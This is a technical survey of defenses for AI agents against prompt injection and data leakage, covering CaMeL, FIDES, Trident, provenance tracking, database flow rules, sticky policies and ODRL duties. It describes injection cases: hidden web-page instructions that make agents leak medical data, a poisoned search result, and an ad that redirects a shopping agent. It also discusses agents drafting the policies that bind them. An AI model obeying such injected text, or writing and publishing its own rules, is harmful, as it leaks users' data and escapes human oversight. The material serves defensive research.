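FIDES takes its second model from the dual-model pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a model without tools reads untrusted text on behalf of a model that has tools and never sees that text. The two exchange only variable names, so an injected instruction cannot reach a tool. In the strict version, the model with tools can't react to anything the other model finds.

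CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this into a complete system. The first model writes a whole program from the user's request before the agent reads any data, and ordinary software runs the program and tracks labels through it. An attacker's text therefore cannot change the program, but the agent also cannot adapt it when a legitimate document calls for something unexpected.

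Much of this problem does not show up in AgentDojo, since only 20 of its 97 tasks have plans that depend on the data. *Trident* therefore added a benchmark called ReplanInject, with 45 tasks in which the agent has to read untrusted content. In 43 of them, that content determines part of the plan. With GPT-4.1, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed the task in only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs it blocked a harmless call because the call depended on untrusted data, and in another 377 the second model failed to extract what the program needed.

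### Sub-agents that keep their tools

In the dual-model pattern, any model that reads untrusted text has no tools. Zhou and colleagues argue that this is stricter than necessary. In their system, ELBA, the agent acts by writing short Haskell programs. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it uses an operation outside the permitted set. To examine untrusted data, the program starts a sub-agent whose policy is at least as strict as its parent's. The sub-agent keeps its tools, but the label check at each call determines which ones still work. After it reads a web page, for example, its privileges drop to those of the page's source.

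At the insurer, a sub-agent that has read the hospital's report could still look up a treatment code in an internal database before drafting a letter. Under CaMeL, the main model would have to plan for that lookup in advance.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two systems on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks using models from 2026.

| Tasks completed, out of 21 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
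|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBA with label checks | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| CaMeL with label checks | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| ELBA without checks | 18 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| CaMeL without checks | 15 | 16 | 17 | 13 |

With label checks, ELBA completed six to eight fewer tasks and CaMeL nine to twelve fewer. With only 21 tasks, the difference between the two systems for Opus 4.8 could be chance, but it also appeared in a larger set of runs under attack, where ELBA completed 49 of 105 tasks and CaMeL completed 30. ELBA took about three times as long to run because it calls the model again whenever it needs to respond to new data.

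All four models resisted every one of AgentDojo's stock attacks even without label checks, which is why Zhou and colleagues also ran their worst-case simulation. These attacks are therefore no longer much use for testing defenses for current models.

ELBA also requires developers to write the software around the agent in the same typed language. The type checker then covers code such as retry logic, where Garby and colleagues found one of CaMeL's leaks.

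Types can also restrict where content comes from. In another test, agents compiled lists of references on computer science topics. ELBA's agent could write only entries it had fetched from DBLP, a bibliographic database, and none of its 925 entries was invented. An ordinary agent with web search got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of its 1,002 entries, and made about four times as many model calls. The restriction works because the agent can select and sort trusted entries but cannot edit them. A summary of a medical report has to be new text, so this method can't preserve its trusted status.

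### A budget for untrusted influence

Trident gives three models separate jobs. Suppose Ana asks the agent to deal with a clinic's letter, which turns out to be a request to pay an invoice. Before any model opens the letter, a policy model writes the rules for the task from Ana's request and the administrator's standing policy. The rules might allow one payment, up to a fixed amount, to a clinic account in the insurer's records. A data model, which has no tools, then reads the letter and answers set questions about it. A planning model uses those answers to choose the tool calls. If someone has inserted a new bank account number into the letter, the planning model doesn't receive it, and a payment to that account would break the rules anyway.

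FIDES can limit the size of a single answer, but it doesn't add the answers up. Trident does. A question with k possible answers costs log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no question costs one bit and a choice among eight options costs three. Learning whether a call succeeded can cost another bit. If the administrator sets a budget of β bits for answers and σ bits for this feedback, then the untrusted text can lead to at most

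2^(β + σ)

different visible courses of action, with the user's inputs and the models' random choices held fixed. The paper's authors proved this and checked the proof in Lean.

The bound is loose at realistic budgets. A typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, and even a total of 24 bits allows about 16.8 million courses of action. The budgets in the main experiments were too high to stop anything, so Trident's results came from hiding the text, enforcing the rules and asking the user.

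The next table gives Trident's own measurements of the competing systems, with GPT-4.1 first and Sonnet 4.5 second in each cell. "With approvals" means the software requests a person's approval for a call that fails the policy, and the experimenters granted every request. Trident's figures also include approvals.

| | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack (%) | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack (%) | Approval requests per attacked ReplanInject run | Cost per AgentDojo run |
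|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.5 / 86.6 | 20.2 / 58.9 | None | $0.012 / $0.053 |
| CaMeL | 42.3 / 46.4 | 9.8 / 8.8 | None | $0.034 / $0.076 |
| FIDES | 25.8 / 38.1 | 5.1 / 3.3 | None | $0.025 / $0.100 |
| FIDES with approvals | 50.5 / 84.5 | 36.6 / 75.2 | 1.19 / 1.46 | $0.026 / $0.117 |
| Trident | 68.0 / 79.4 | 54.2 / 64.4 | 0.91 / 1.18 | $0.119 / $0.144 |

Trident's advantage is largest with the weaker model, and so is its extra cost, at about ten times the undefended agent's. With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more tasks than Trident on both benchmarks. But in 90% of its ReplanInject runs with that model, its planning model read free text derived from untrusted data, and from then on the person approving calls was the only protection. When that person approved everything, 6.0% of attacks on FIDES succeeded, compared with 3.4% for Trident. No attacks succeeded against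 either system when the person rejected every request that showed the attacker's call.

A more basic gap for the insurer is that Trident's labels record only whether data is trusted, and its guarantee does not cover confidentiality. The rules for a task can limit who receives messages, but no list of permitted readers carries over from the medical report to its summary. *Trident* suggests adding confidentiality labels or a separate budget for what each recipient learns.

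### Whether the checks make agents useless

These figures partly support the objection that deterministic checks make agents useless. On tasks where the plan depends on the data, CaMeL and FIDES without approvals completed fewer than one in ten under attack, which few users would accept. The objection is weaker elsewhere. With Sonnet 4.5 and a person to approve exceptions, FIDES completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's tasks, about two points below the undefended agent. GPT-4.1 lost 32 points in the same comparison, so the loss depends heavily on how well the model works within the restrictions.

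Enforcement caused few of Trident's failures. Its developers examined 48 failed ReplanInject runs and found only one in which the planning model needed text that the system had hidden. In most of the others, a model had picked the wrong record or tool, misread the document or stopped too early.

Kolluri and colleagues think that the usual comparison is unfair in the first place. Undefended agents get credit for every task they finish, but companies rarely let them act alone. GitHub Copilot Chat, for instance, asks the user before any tool call that does more than read. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count approvals as well as tasks:

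TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) ÷ (all tasks)

At k = 0, the agent works alone. With no limit on k, the measure is the ordinary completion rate. Earlier studies compared labeled agents at k = 0 with undefended agents with no limit on k.

By this count, labels save work, because the software asks for approval only when it cannot show that a call is safe. On AgentDojo, a basic labeled agent cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the model the labels and policies and requires it to justify opening a variable before doing so. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and cut total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks that an agent can plan without seeing the data.

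Part of the reduction in approvals comes from asking the user to endorse data instead of individual actions. Suppose an untrusted email lists ten things to do. If the agent opens it without an endorsement, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten separate actions. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the email once and then carry out all ten. A lot depends on that one decision, because a user who misses an injected eleventh item has endorsed that too. The approval counts come from runs without attacks and assume that the user agrees to everything, so they measure how often the software interrupts the user, not how well the user decides.

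Prudentia has no equivalent shortcut for confidentiality. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users declassify data in the same way but decided against it, because whether a release is appropriate usually depends on the situation. The insurer's approver would therefore have to review the recipient and text of each message to the clinic separately.

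## Provenance: working out which sources an output came from

Provenance is a record of which sources and steps produced a piece of data. W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013), which introduces the web standards body's format for such records, adds the people involved to this definition and describes the records as a way to judge the data's quality and reliability. A label, by contrast, controls what may happen to the data next. The insurer's summary might have the label {Ben, Cy} and a provenance record showing that an agent wrote it in March from a medical report and a premium note.

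The difference matters when a restriction changes after an agent has used the data. Suppose that in April the hospital removes Ben from the report's reader list. The summary's label still includes him, because the software computed the label in March and kept only the result. With the provenance record, the software can look up the current lists for both sources and compute the label again:

{Ana, Cy} ∩ {Ben, Cy, Dee} = {Cy}

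Myers and Liskov's owner-by-owner labels could handle this change too. But if the hospital discovers it sent the wrong patient's report and wants to withdraw everything derived from it, those labels identify only the hospital, not the report.

A provenance record identifies the sources of an output, but a guard still has to fetch the current rules for each source to decide whether a use is allowed. That lookup fails once someone has deleted the source and its rules.

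For an agent, the record has to cover a whole run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines execution provenance as a graph that connects the documents, tool results, notes and messages in a run to the steps that used or produced them. The paper distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that influenced it, since a false note in memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. An agent's citations show, at best, which sources support its answer, but usage restrictions depend on influence, because a confidential report can shape an email that never cites it.

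### Ten documents in, two used

A harness can easily log that a model read ten documents before writing a summary, but not which of them the model used. If the model used only two, giving the summary the restrictions of all ten is safe but causes label creep. Applying only the restrictions of those two would be accurate, but the harness would have to identify them from 45 possible pairs, or from 1,024 possible subsets if the number of documents used is also unknown.

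One shortcut is to ask the model which sources it used. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, tried this with questions about invented people's birth dates and Social Security numbers, giving the model 14 documents at a time. The smaller of two Llama-2 models identified exactly the right documents for 1.6% of the questions, and the larger one for 12.7%. Newer models would probably do better. But an attacker who can write to one of the documents may also be able to influence which sources the model lists.

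Siddiqui and colleagues' own method finds a label by experiment:

1. The model answers the question from all the documents, as usual.
2. The software tries a more permissive label. It sets aside every document too restricted for that label and measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer from the rest. If the answer is still nearly as likely, the label becomes a candidate.
3. The software picks a candidate, and the model answers again using only the documents that the label allows.
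4. The software discards the first answer and returns the second one with the more permissive label.

The test in the second step uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a piece of text. Let x be the question, y the first answer, C all the documents, and C_L the documents allowed under label L. Then L is a candidate if

perplexity(y | x, C_L) − perplexity(y | x, C) ≤ λ

where λ is a tolerance that the designer sets.

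Suppose Ana asks for the patient's treatment dates after the agent has read the medical report, premium note, fraud check and staffing memo. The join of their labels permits no readers. The medical report is the only document that Ana, Ben and Cy may all read, so only it remains under the label {Ana, Ben, Cy}. If the model would give nearly the same dates from the report alone, it answers again using only the report, and all three may read the new answer.

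Regeneration makes the method safe. The model wrote the first answer with the staffing memo in its context, so that answer may contain something from the memo even if the test found no sign of it. The test can make mistakes, and an injected instruction might make its result wrong. But the model writes the second answer without the memo in its context, so a wrong estimate can make the answer worse without putting the memo's contents into it. A narrow leak remains because the choice of label still depends on all the documents. If the memo changes the first answer, the test may fail and the answer may stay restricted, and anyone who notices this learns a little about the memo.

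On the 14-document questions, the method found exactly the right sets 86% of the time with each model. Siddiqui and colleagues also wrote 20 agent conversations in which the answer didn't need an untrusted source. The method improved the label in 17 of these with the smaller model and 19 with the larger, and the new answers matched the reference answers about as well as the old ones. On 647 questions about news articles, it improved the label less often, for 57% with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. The conversations and news questions used trust labels, so they provide less evidence about reader lists.

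The method needs extra model calls. With two labels, such as public and secret, there is just one alternative to test, however many documents the agent has read, but with reader lists the number of possible labels can grow exponentially with the number of documents. An agent that knows from the start that a summary is for Ben doesn't need the search, since it can leave out whatever Ben isn't allowed to read. The search is most useful when nobody yet knows where the text will go.

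### Tracing influence after a run

Siddiqui and colleagues assign a label to one answer at a time. NeuroTaint, the tracker from *Ghost in the Agent*, works on the log of a finished run and can follow data across several runs. It looks for three ways a source might have affected a consequential tool call.

| Kind of influence | Example | How NeuroTaint looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied or reworded content | A hidden instruction on a web page makes an agent put a patient's cancer history into a memo, in new words | Compares exact text, overlapping strings and meaning, both for the whole source and for short passages |
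| Influence on a decision | A poisoned search result makes an agent send its research to an outside address | Asks a model whether the agent would have made the same call if the search had found nothing relevant |
| Reuse through memory | An agent saves a confidential forecast, and days later another session uses it in a report | Stores the source's marking with the note and restores it when an agent retrieves the note |

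The check for influence on a decision relies on a model to judge a run that never took place and to score its own confidence in that judgment. This is weaker than regeneration, where the software removes the source and uses the resulting answer.

To test the tracker, its developers built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, the source is meant to reach or influence the tool call. The figures given earlier for NeuroTaint and FIDES on implicit flows come from this set. These are the totals:

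| | Influences found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |

F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of real cases found, and its maximum is 1. FIDES did about as well as random guessing. Most of NeuroTaint's false alarms involved outputs on the same topic as the source, or facts that the model could have produced without it. In most of the cases NeuroTaint missed, repeated rewording had left little of the original.

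The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because it is designed to block calls during a run and to err on the side of caution. FIDES also raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. That may reflect how the researchers connected it to those frameworks more than any weakness in labels. On two older benchmarks that test only whether an agent did something unsafe, the systems had nearly equal F1 scores, at 0.76 each on ToolEmu and 0.99 each on the basic version of InjecAgent. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalog that tests the complete chain from source to output, so an independent comparison would need a new one.

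TaintBench scores also depend on the agent's model. The main test used GPT-4.1 mini, partly because stronger models may refuse a suspicious request before any data reaches a tool. When the agent used Claude Opus 4.6 instead, the share of influences that NeuroTaint found fell from 94% to 55%. This drop doesn't show how many real cases NeuroTaint overlooked, because the benchmark counts a scenario as a miss even if the agent refused and no influence occurred.

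Because NeuroTaint audits a run after it ends, it can't stop an email from being sent, but it could help the insurer find which emails a withdrawn report had influenced. To do this, the insurer would have to keep detailed logs, which contain another copy of the medical data and so arguably fall under the same 30-day limit.

### Rules about the rows behind an answer

Provenance is easier to establish in a database, because a query defines exactly how input rows become output rows. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) presents a system that uses this to enforce rules while the query runs. An earlier paper on the idea, *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), contrasts such rules with access control, which can't account for how a query's input rows contribute to its output.

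The main example is an agent that prepares a tax return. It reads a table of receipts and fills in a table of expenses, including the percentage of each that counts as a business cost. Three rules apply:

- An expense that comes from a meal receipt may be at most 50% deductible.
- Every expense must come from a real receipt with the same ID number.
- Any result that uses receipts must draw on more than one user's receipts, unless an administrator is asking.

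Suppose the agent, working for an administrator, enters a steak dinner as fully deductible. The receipt exists, and the administrator is exempt from the privacy rule, but the entry breaks the meal rule, so the database drops the row. Access control could not have caught the error, because the agent has to read every receipt to do its job. A check on the expenses table alone would also have missed it, because only the receipt identifies the purchase as a meal.

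Database researchers write provenance as an algebraic expression. If a travel total combines an employee's record e with receipts r₁ and r₂, its provenance is

e·r₁ + e·r₂

In the provenance expression, multiplication connects rows that the query needed together, and addition separates the contributions. A database can run the same query in several equivalent ways, which can change the expression's shape, so Summers's rules use only the expanded list of terms. Recording full provenance can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. The system avoids this by rewriting each query to calculate only what the rule needs, such as the number of different users. This added almost no time across five database engines.

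Rules can also depend on what other tables contain when a query runs. A hospital could let a physician read customer profiles and health records separately but block any query that combines them unless there is a consent record. If the patient withdrew consent and the hospital deleted that record, the next such query would fail without anyone updating a label.

DAPLab, the Columbia University lab that developed the system, also tested whether a language model could do the checking instead. It gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus the meal rule, a query and its results. Each setting had ten queries, five of which broke the rule. Accuracy never exceeded 50%, and GPT 5.5 scored higher than Opus only because it rejected every query. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score of only 0.4 for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in a related test of simple numerical rules.

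These were small tests by people with a competing system to promote. They also don't show that models are bad at applying rules in general. In another of Summers's experiments, GPT-5.2 judged 1,000 database updates without a mistake. That rule covered which status a record could move to next, so the model probably had all the information it needed. In the tests that went badly, the models saw the query and its results but not a record of which rows had produced them, so missing provenance may explain much of the failure.

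Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, extended the approach to agents' tool calls. Their harness stores prompts, tool inputs and tool results as database rows and checks each new call against them. If a call breaks a rule, the harness tells the agent which rule it broke and which records it may draw on. The agent must then write the call as a database query that takes its values from those records. For example, when an advertisement tricks a shopping agent into trying to add diet pills to the cart, the harness blocks the call and directs the agent back to the user's order history.

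On the AgentDyn benchmark, an agent running the open model Qwen3 235B completed 61% of its tasks under this system, and no attacks succeeded. With the specific feedback, task completion was 6.5% higher than without any defense, whereas ending the run at the first violation reduced completion by 36.2%. A language model wrote most of the rules for each task from a few examples that the researchers had corrected, and some were too strict.

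This approach suits values that an agent copies, such as a product number, but a database query can't express how a model turned a medical report into a paragraph. For free text, the rules have to search for known strings, such as a patient's Social Security number, or use another model to judge the content.

### Two permitted totals

Some leaks come from combining answers that are each allowed. Ang and colleagues describe a tax agent that requests a department's total travel reimbursement, then the same total without one employee. Subtracting the second total from the first gives that employee's reimbursement.

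The same trick reveals incomes. Suppose Ana earns $52,000, Ben $61,000, Cy $48,000, Dee $64,000 and Eli $75,000, and the rule requires every total to cover more than one person.

| Query | People included | Answer | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for the team | 5 | $300,000 | Allowed |
| Total without Dee | 4 | $236,000 | Allowed |

Subtracting one from the other gives $64,000, which is Dee's income. Averages are no safer. The privacy-software project OpenDP has a similar worked example with average incomes, and here the averages of $60,000 and $59,000 give

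5 × $60,000 − 4 × $59,000 = $64,000

Requiring larger groups doesn't solve the problem, because someone can compare statistics for a group of 101 people with statistics for the same group without one of them. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that people can almost always get around a ban on statistics about small groups. If one person joins a team and no other pay changes, two consecutive monthly payroll totals reveal the new person's pay, even if nobody intended the leak.

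An agent can work out one person's income by subtracting the total for four people from the total for five. Row-level provenance can't catch this if the software checks each query separately, since both totals pass. Checking the subtraction doesn't help either if the rule only counts contributors, because the provenance would include all five people even if the agent did the whole calculation in one query. Four of the incomes cancel out, but provenance records that a row was used in a calculation, not whether it still affects the result.

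A different rule, applied to the provenance of several queries at once, could catch it. Write each total as a list of ones and zeros showing whose income it includes, in the order Ana, Ben, Cy, Dee, Eli. Then

(1, 1, 1, 1, 1) − (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0)

Row-level provenance supplies these lists. The totals reveal someone's income whenever adding and subtracting multiples of the lists can cancel out everyone but that person. Checking queries two at a time can miss this. Suppose the totals are $113,000 for Ana and Ben, $109,000 for Ben and Cy, and $100,000 for Ana and Cy. No two of these totals reveal anyone's income, but adding the two that include Ana and subtracting the third gives $104,000, which is twice her income.

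To apply this rule, a guard would need a history of every answer and everyone who received it, including people who might pool what they know. *Data Flow Control* covers single queries, and DAPLab lists tracking across several agent turns as future work. According to Summers, an older system called DataLawyer could apply rules to the provenance of other queries, but it more than doubled the time every query took.

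Even a complete history would leave out what recipients already know. Given a total of $139,000 for Dee and Eli, Eli can subtract his own $75,000 and learn that Dee's share is $64,000. Inexact estimates can also do harm. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* describes attacks that use aggregate statistics to approximate a sensitive fact about everyone in a dataset.

Agents make such combinations more likely because they routinely split a question into many queries. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Agents Under Attack* that ordinary database access control may miss a leak that builds up across queries.

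The pieces can also come from different agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested two defenses for this case. When each agent tried to work out what the person asking might infer, the agents leaked less information but became less useful for harmless requests. Agents that consulted each other before answering balanced preventing leaks and staying useful better.

For statistics, the usual remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that any answer is almost as likely with one person's data as without it. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines for evaluating products said to provide it. A parameter called ε sets the strength of the protection, and each further question uses up more of a fixed privacy budget. If the insurer caps incomes at $100,000 and uses ε = 1 for a single total, the standard method changes that total by about $100,000 on average.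 That much noise makes a five-person total useless but changes a $300 million payroll by only about 0.03%. Differential privacy offers little help with the summary of a medical report, because a randomly altered diagnosis would be worse than none.

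## Sticky policies: attaching terms of use to the data itself

A sticky policy is a set of terms of use attached to data so that they go wherever it goes. Labels and provenance records usually stay in the systems that keep them, so if the insurer sends a medical report to an outside clinic, the clinic receives the text without the reader list {Ana, Ben, Cy}, and it can't search the insurer's records for the report's sources and their rules. A sticky policy travels in the same package as the report, in a form that the clinic's software can read.

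The idea came from research on how companies handle customer data. In 2002, Karjoth, Schunter and Waidner argued that people's privacy preferences should travel with their data so that software could always enforce them, but they did not suggest a secure way to attach the preferences to the data. *Towards Accountable Management of Identity and Privacy* (Casassa Mont, Pearson and Bramhall, 2003) proposed a stronger binding, and *Sticky Policies* (Pearson and Casassa Mont, 2011) described how encryption can provide it.

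These policies can list permitted purposes, approved machines or networks, forbidden recipients, and duties such as deletion. In one of the paper's examples, a patient lets a hospital pass on a record only to research teams. The teams must delete it after three years, and the patient wants to be notified each time someone passes it on.

### How the encrypted version works

The method relies on a trust authority, an organization that withholds the decryption key until the recipient meets the terms. It could be a consumer group or a certification body. Suppose the insurer has approval to send the report to the clinic, on condition that only the clinic's doctors read it and the clinic deletes it after 30 days.

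1. The insurer writes these terms as a policy P. It generates a random key K and encrypts the report with it.
2. The insurer computes h(P), a short fingerprint of the policy that changes if anyone edits the text. It encrypts K and h(P) together so that only the trust authority can open them, then signs the result.
3. The clinic receives the policy, the locked key, the signature and the encrypted report. It forwards everything except the report to the authority.
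4. The authority verifies the signature and checks whether the clinic meets the terms. It may ask the clinic for a signed promise, consult a blacklist or test remotely which software the clinic runs. It keeps a log of what the clinic promised.
5. If the checks succeed, the authority encrypts K and h(P) so that only the clinic can open them. The clinic confirms that the policy matches its fingerprint and decrypts the report.

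Writing E_TA for encryption that only the authority can undo, the package in the third step contains

P, E_TA(K, h(P)), the insurer's signature on E_TA(K, h(P)), E_K(report)

If the clinic changed "30 days" to "300 days", the policy would no longer match the fingerprint encrypted alongside the key. In a variant called identifier-based encryption, the policy text serves as the encryption key, and the authority creates the matching decryption key only when someone qualifies for it. A decryption key created from an edited policy wouldn't open the report.

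The sender can also encrypt each field separately, so that the clinic can open the treatment dates but not the diagnosis. If one authority seems too powerful or too likely to be offline, the sender can split the key among several authorities and require, say, any three of five to cooperate.

The clinic can repeat the procedure to send the report to a laboratory. It may add its own terms to the original ones, so the policy gets stricter along the chain, much as labels do under a join.

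Pearson and Casassa Mont also worked on EnCoRe, a British research project that let people change their consent after sharing data. Its software keeps a registry of where each person's data has gone and sends consent changes to those organizations in batches. If a recipient doesn't run compatible software, the sender's system estimates how well the recipient can protect the data and may remove details before sending it. The insurer could do the same for a clinic that can't honor labels, though the clinic may then receive less data than it needs.

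### After decryption

The encryption protects the report only until the clinic opens it. The clinic then has an ordinary readable copy, and compliance with the terms depends on its software and honesty. The authority's log can prove that the clinic promised to delete the report, but not that it did. Pearson and Casassa Mont acknowledged this limit and considered operating systems that would keep controlling the data after release, but judged that the available designs either scaled poorly or required too much of recipients' machines. Contracts may make the promise more reliable, as may hardware that can prove which software it runs.

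An agent that only forwards the report can pass on the encrypted package without a key, much as a FIDES agent passes on a variable without opening it. But to summarize the report, an agent needs the readable text in its context, so the report must be decrypted first. The summary is new text with no policy attached. Ordinary software would have to encrypt it under the combined terms of everything the agent had read, and would need labels or provenance to determine those terms.

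### Checking during use

In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, Park and Sandhu (2004) extended access control from a one-time check to checks that continue while someone is using the data. Their model has three kinds of check, and each can happen before use, during use or both.

| Kind of check | What it examines | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Facts about the user and the data | Ana works in claims | Ana still works in claims |
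| Obligation | Something the user must do | Ana has entered a claim number | Ana keeps an activity log running |
| Condition | The surroundings | The request comes from the office network | The company has not declared a security alert |

Using the data can also change the facts that the next check relies on. If Ana may open the report five times, each opening reduces the number she has left. These updates can happen before, during or after use, or not at all. Park and Sandhu count 16 useful combinations of checks and updates. Authorizations and obligations have seven each, because updates during use serve little purpose when the only check comes beforehand. Conditions have two, because they never update anything.

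Continuing checks matter more for agents than for someone opening a file, because one agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls. If Ana leaves the claims team at noon, an agent that checked her rights only at nine would keep reading medical reports for her, whereas an agent whose guard repeats the check at every call would stop.

Park and Sandhu use "obligation" only for what a user must do before or during an access, whereas Pretschner and colleagues applied it to all restrictions on the recipient's future behavior. To avoid extra complexity, Park and Sandhu left duties that apply regardless of any request out of their core models. Their model can therefore block access to the report on day 31, but it has no component that makes anyone delete the report. If the data has left the owner's machine, the model also needs trustworthy checking software on the recipient's machine, which the paper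 does not try to design.

### Writing the terms in ODRL

The clinic's software can apply the insurer's terms only if both organizations use a common language for them. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) defines one, the Open Digital Rights Language. An ODRL policy is a group of rules about an asset, which can be any resource with an identifier. A permission allows an action, a prohibition forbids one, and a duty requires one. Constraints limit when a rule applies. The "assigner" issues a rule and the "assignee" receives it.

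Suppose the insurer received the medical report from the hospital on June 1. In simplified ODRL, the original restrictions might look like this:

```
{
  "@type": "Agreement",
  "assigner": "hospital",
  "target": "medical-report-17",

  "permission": [
    { "assignee": "claims-staff",
      "action": "read",
      "constraint": "purpose = handle-this-claim" },

    { "assignee": "claims-staff",
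      "action": "distribute",
      "duty": "obtain consent from the approver" }
  ],

  "prohibition": [
    { "assignee": "insurer",
      "action": "use",
      "constraint": "purpose = pricing" }
  ],

  "obligation": [
    { "assignee": "insurer",
      "action": "delete",
      "constraint": "date no later than July 1" }
  ]
}
```

The prohibition names one use that the insurer's purpose limit was already meant to exclude. Whether the policy grants permissions depends on its type. An agreement grants them to a named recipient, whereas an offer only advertises terms. W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* defines a third type, the set, which grants no privileges to anyone.

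Both the approval and the deletion are duties in ODRL. The approval is a condition for using a permission, while the deletion is required even if nobody opens the report. W3C's work on ODRL's formal semantics lists both kinds of duty and two others, which cover what someone must do after breaking a rule.

ODRL states the terms precisely for software, but a guard still needs a reliable source for facts such as the agent's purpose. The rules name only "medical-report-17", so a summary of that report needs its own identifier and policy, or a rule that extends the original policy to it.

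### Carrying out a duty before the model reads the data

ODRL does not assign anyone to carry out a duty. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) examines the resulting gap in dataspaces, which are networks of organizations that exchange data under negotiated terms. Each organization runs a connector, a program that negotiates an agreement, checks it and allows or refuses a transfer. The open-source Eclipse connector can also stop a transfer in progress, but it never changes the content. If an agreement includes a duty to anonymize a record before release, the connector can approve the transfer and send the record with the names still in it.

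This arrangement worked fairly well when the recipient was a conventional program run by an organization that the supplier could sue. But an agent isn't a party to the contract, and the agent that reads the data may be several delegations away from the organization that signed the contract.

Lee and Lee, who work at the Korea Trade Network, tested a remedy on certificates of origin, which are customs documents showing where goods were made. They sorted each certificate's fields into three classes:

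- F0 covers public trade facts, such as the country of origin.
- F1 covers commercial quantities, such as the declared value.
- F2 covers identities, namely the exporter, the producer and the consignee, who receives the goods.

The agreement let an agent read F0 and F1 but required F2 to be removed. The researchers' software translated this duty into a rule for a gateway between the tool and the model. When the tool returned a certificate, the gateway deleted the F2 fields and passed on the rest. The comparison systems either stated the duty in the model's prompt or used a filter that controls which tools the model can see.

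| | Duty in the prompt | Tool filter | Compiled duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where protected fields reached the model's input, out of 105 | 105 | 105 | 0 |
| Cases where protected values outside the named fields reached it, out of 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Harmless requests that put a protected value in a live model's context | 220 of 220 | 220 of 220 | 0 of 220 |
| Hostile requests that did so | 219 of 219 | 219 of 219 | 0 of 219 |
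| Hostile requests where the model's answer revealed the value | 56 of 219 | 54 of 219 | 0 of 219 |

The 105 exposures in the first row follow from how these systems work. No model ran in that test, and neither a prompt instruction nor a filter on tool visibility can change what a tool returns. The zero is more informative, because the software had to derive the right rule and apply it to nested, repeated and reordered fields without deleting permitted ones. Zero failures is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3.5% for similar documents.

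The live tests covered nine model configurations, whose answers varied widely. With the duty in the prompt, three configurations never revealed a protected value under hostile requests. A small open model, Qwen3 8B, accounted for 47 of the 56 leaks. A model that keeps a value out of its answer could still put it in a note or a tool call, so the value's absence from the answer is weak evidence that the model followed the duty. Compiling the duty did not make the agents less useful on harmless requests, where every system succeeded 219 times out of 220.

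In a separate set of tests with the duty in the prompt, 52 of 895 hostile requests ended with a protected value in the answer. In 27 of those 52, the model refused the request but still revealed the value by quoting it while explaining why.

Lee and Lee wrote 16 harder cases, in which the protected value appeared in free text or a scan, survived as a fragment, or could be worked out from permitted fields. Their automatic scoring could recognize the value in only seven of these, and the compiled duty left it exposed in all seven. For example, a gateway that removes a "consignee" field leaves the same name in a remarks box. These failures matter more for medical data, because a doctor's letter may mention the diagnosis anywhere. The insurer could still use this method for a structured billing form. Even on structured forms, removing names does not guarantee anonymity, because the remaining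 fields may identify a small exporter.

In smaller tests, the gateway also enforced provenance and retention rules. It wrote the required provenance record before release in all 10 applicable cases, while no record appeared without it. It also blocked access to all seven expired files, which otherwise stayed readable. This enforces retention limits on files the gateway controls, but not on notes or emails that an agent has made from them.

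The researchers also checked that such a duty could come from a real negotiation between two connectors. The standard vocabulary had no term for removing a class of fields before an agent reads them, and the connector rejected the new term. After the researchers added it, with 18 lines of changes to existing files and two short new files, the duty appeared in both parties' copies of the negotiated agreement. Rerunning the 105 cases with that agreement gave the same result. This is good evidence that the two ends can connect, but both organizations would need to adopt the extension.

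### Agents that write their own rules

A compiled duty protects data only as well as the policy behind it. Agents can already draft ODRL policies, and a connector enforces whatever policy its owner publishes. Lee and Lee examined four systems that use language models to write policies or their underlying vocabularies. None of the systems included a step where a person or program authorized the result for real use.

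An agent that could publish its own draft policy would be writing the rules that bind it. Lee and Lee call this the authorship hazard. They argue that agents may propose policies, but a policy should take effect only after a person approves it. In their design, the publishing software accepts a draft only with an approval tied to that exact text. Each approval works once and expires quickly, and agents cannot issue one.

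Requiring a person to approve each policy prevents an agent from publishing one by itself, but the agent can still influence that person. To draft a policy for an old database, an agent has to read column names and sample values, where an attacker may have hidden instructions. Those instructions could lead the agent to write a harmful draft that looks routine, and a busy reviewer could approve it.

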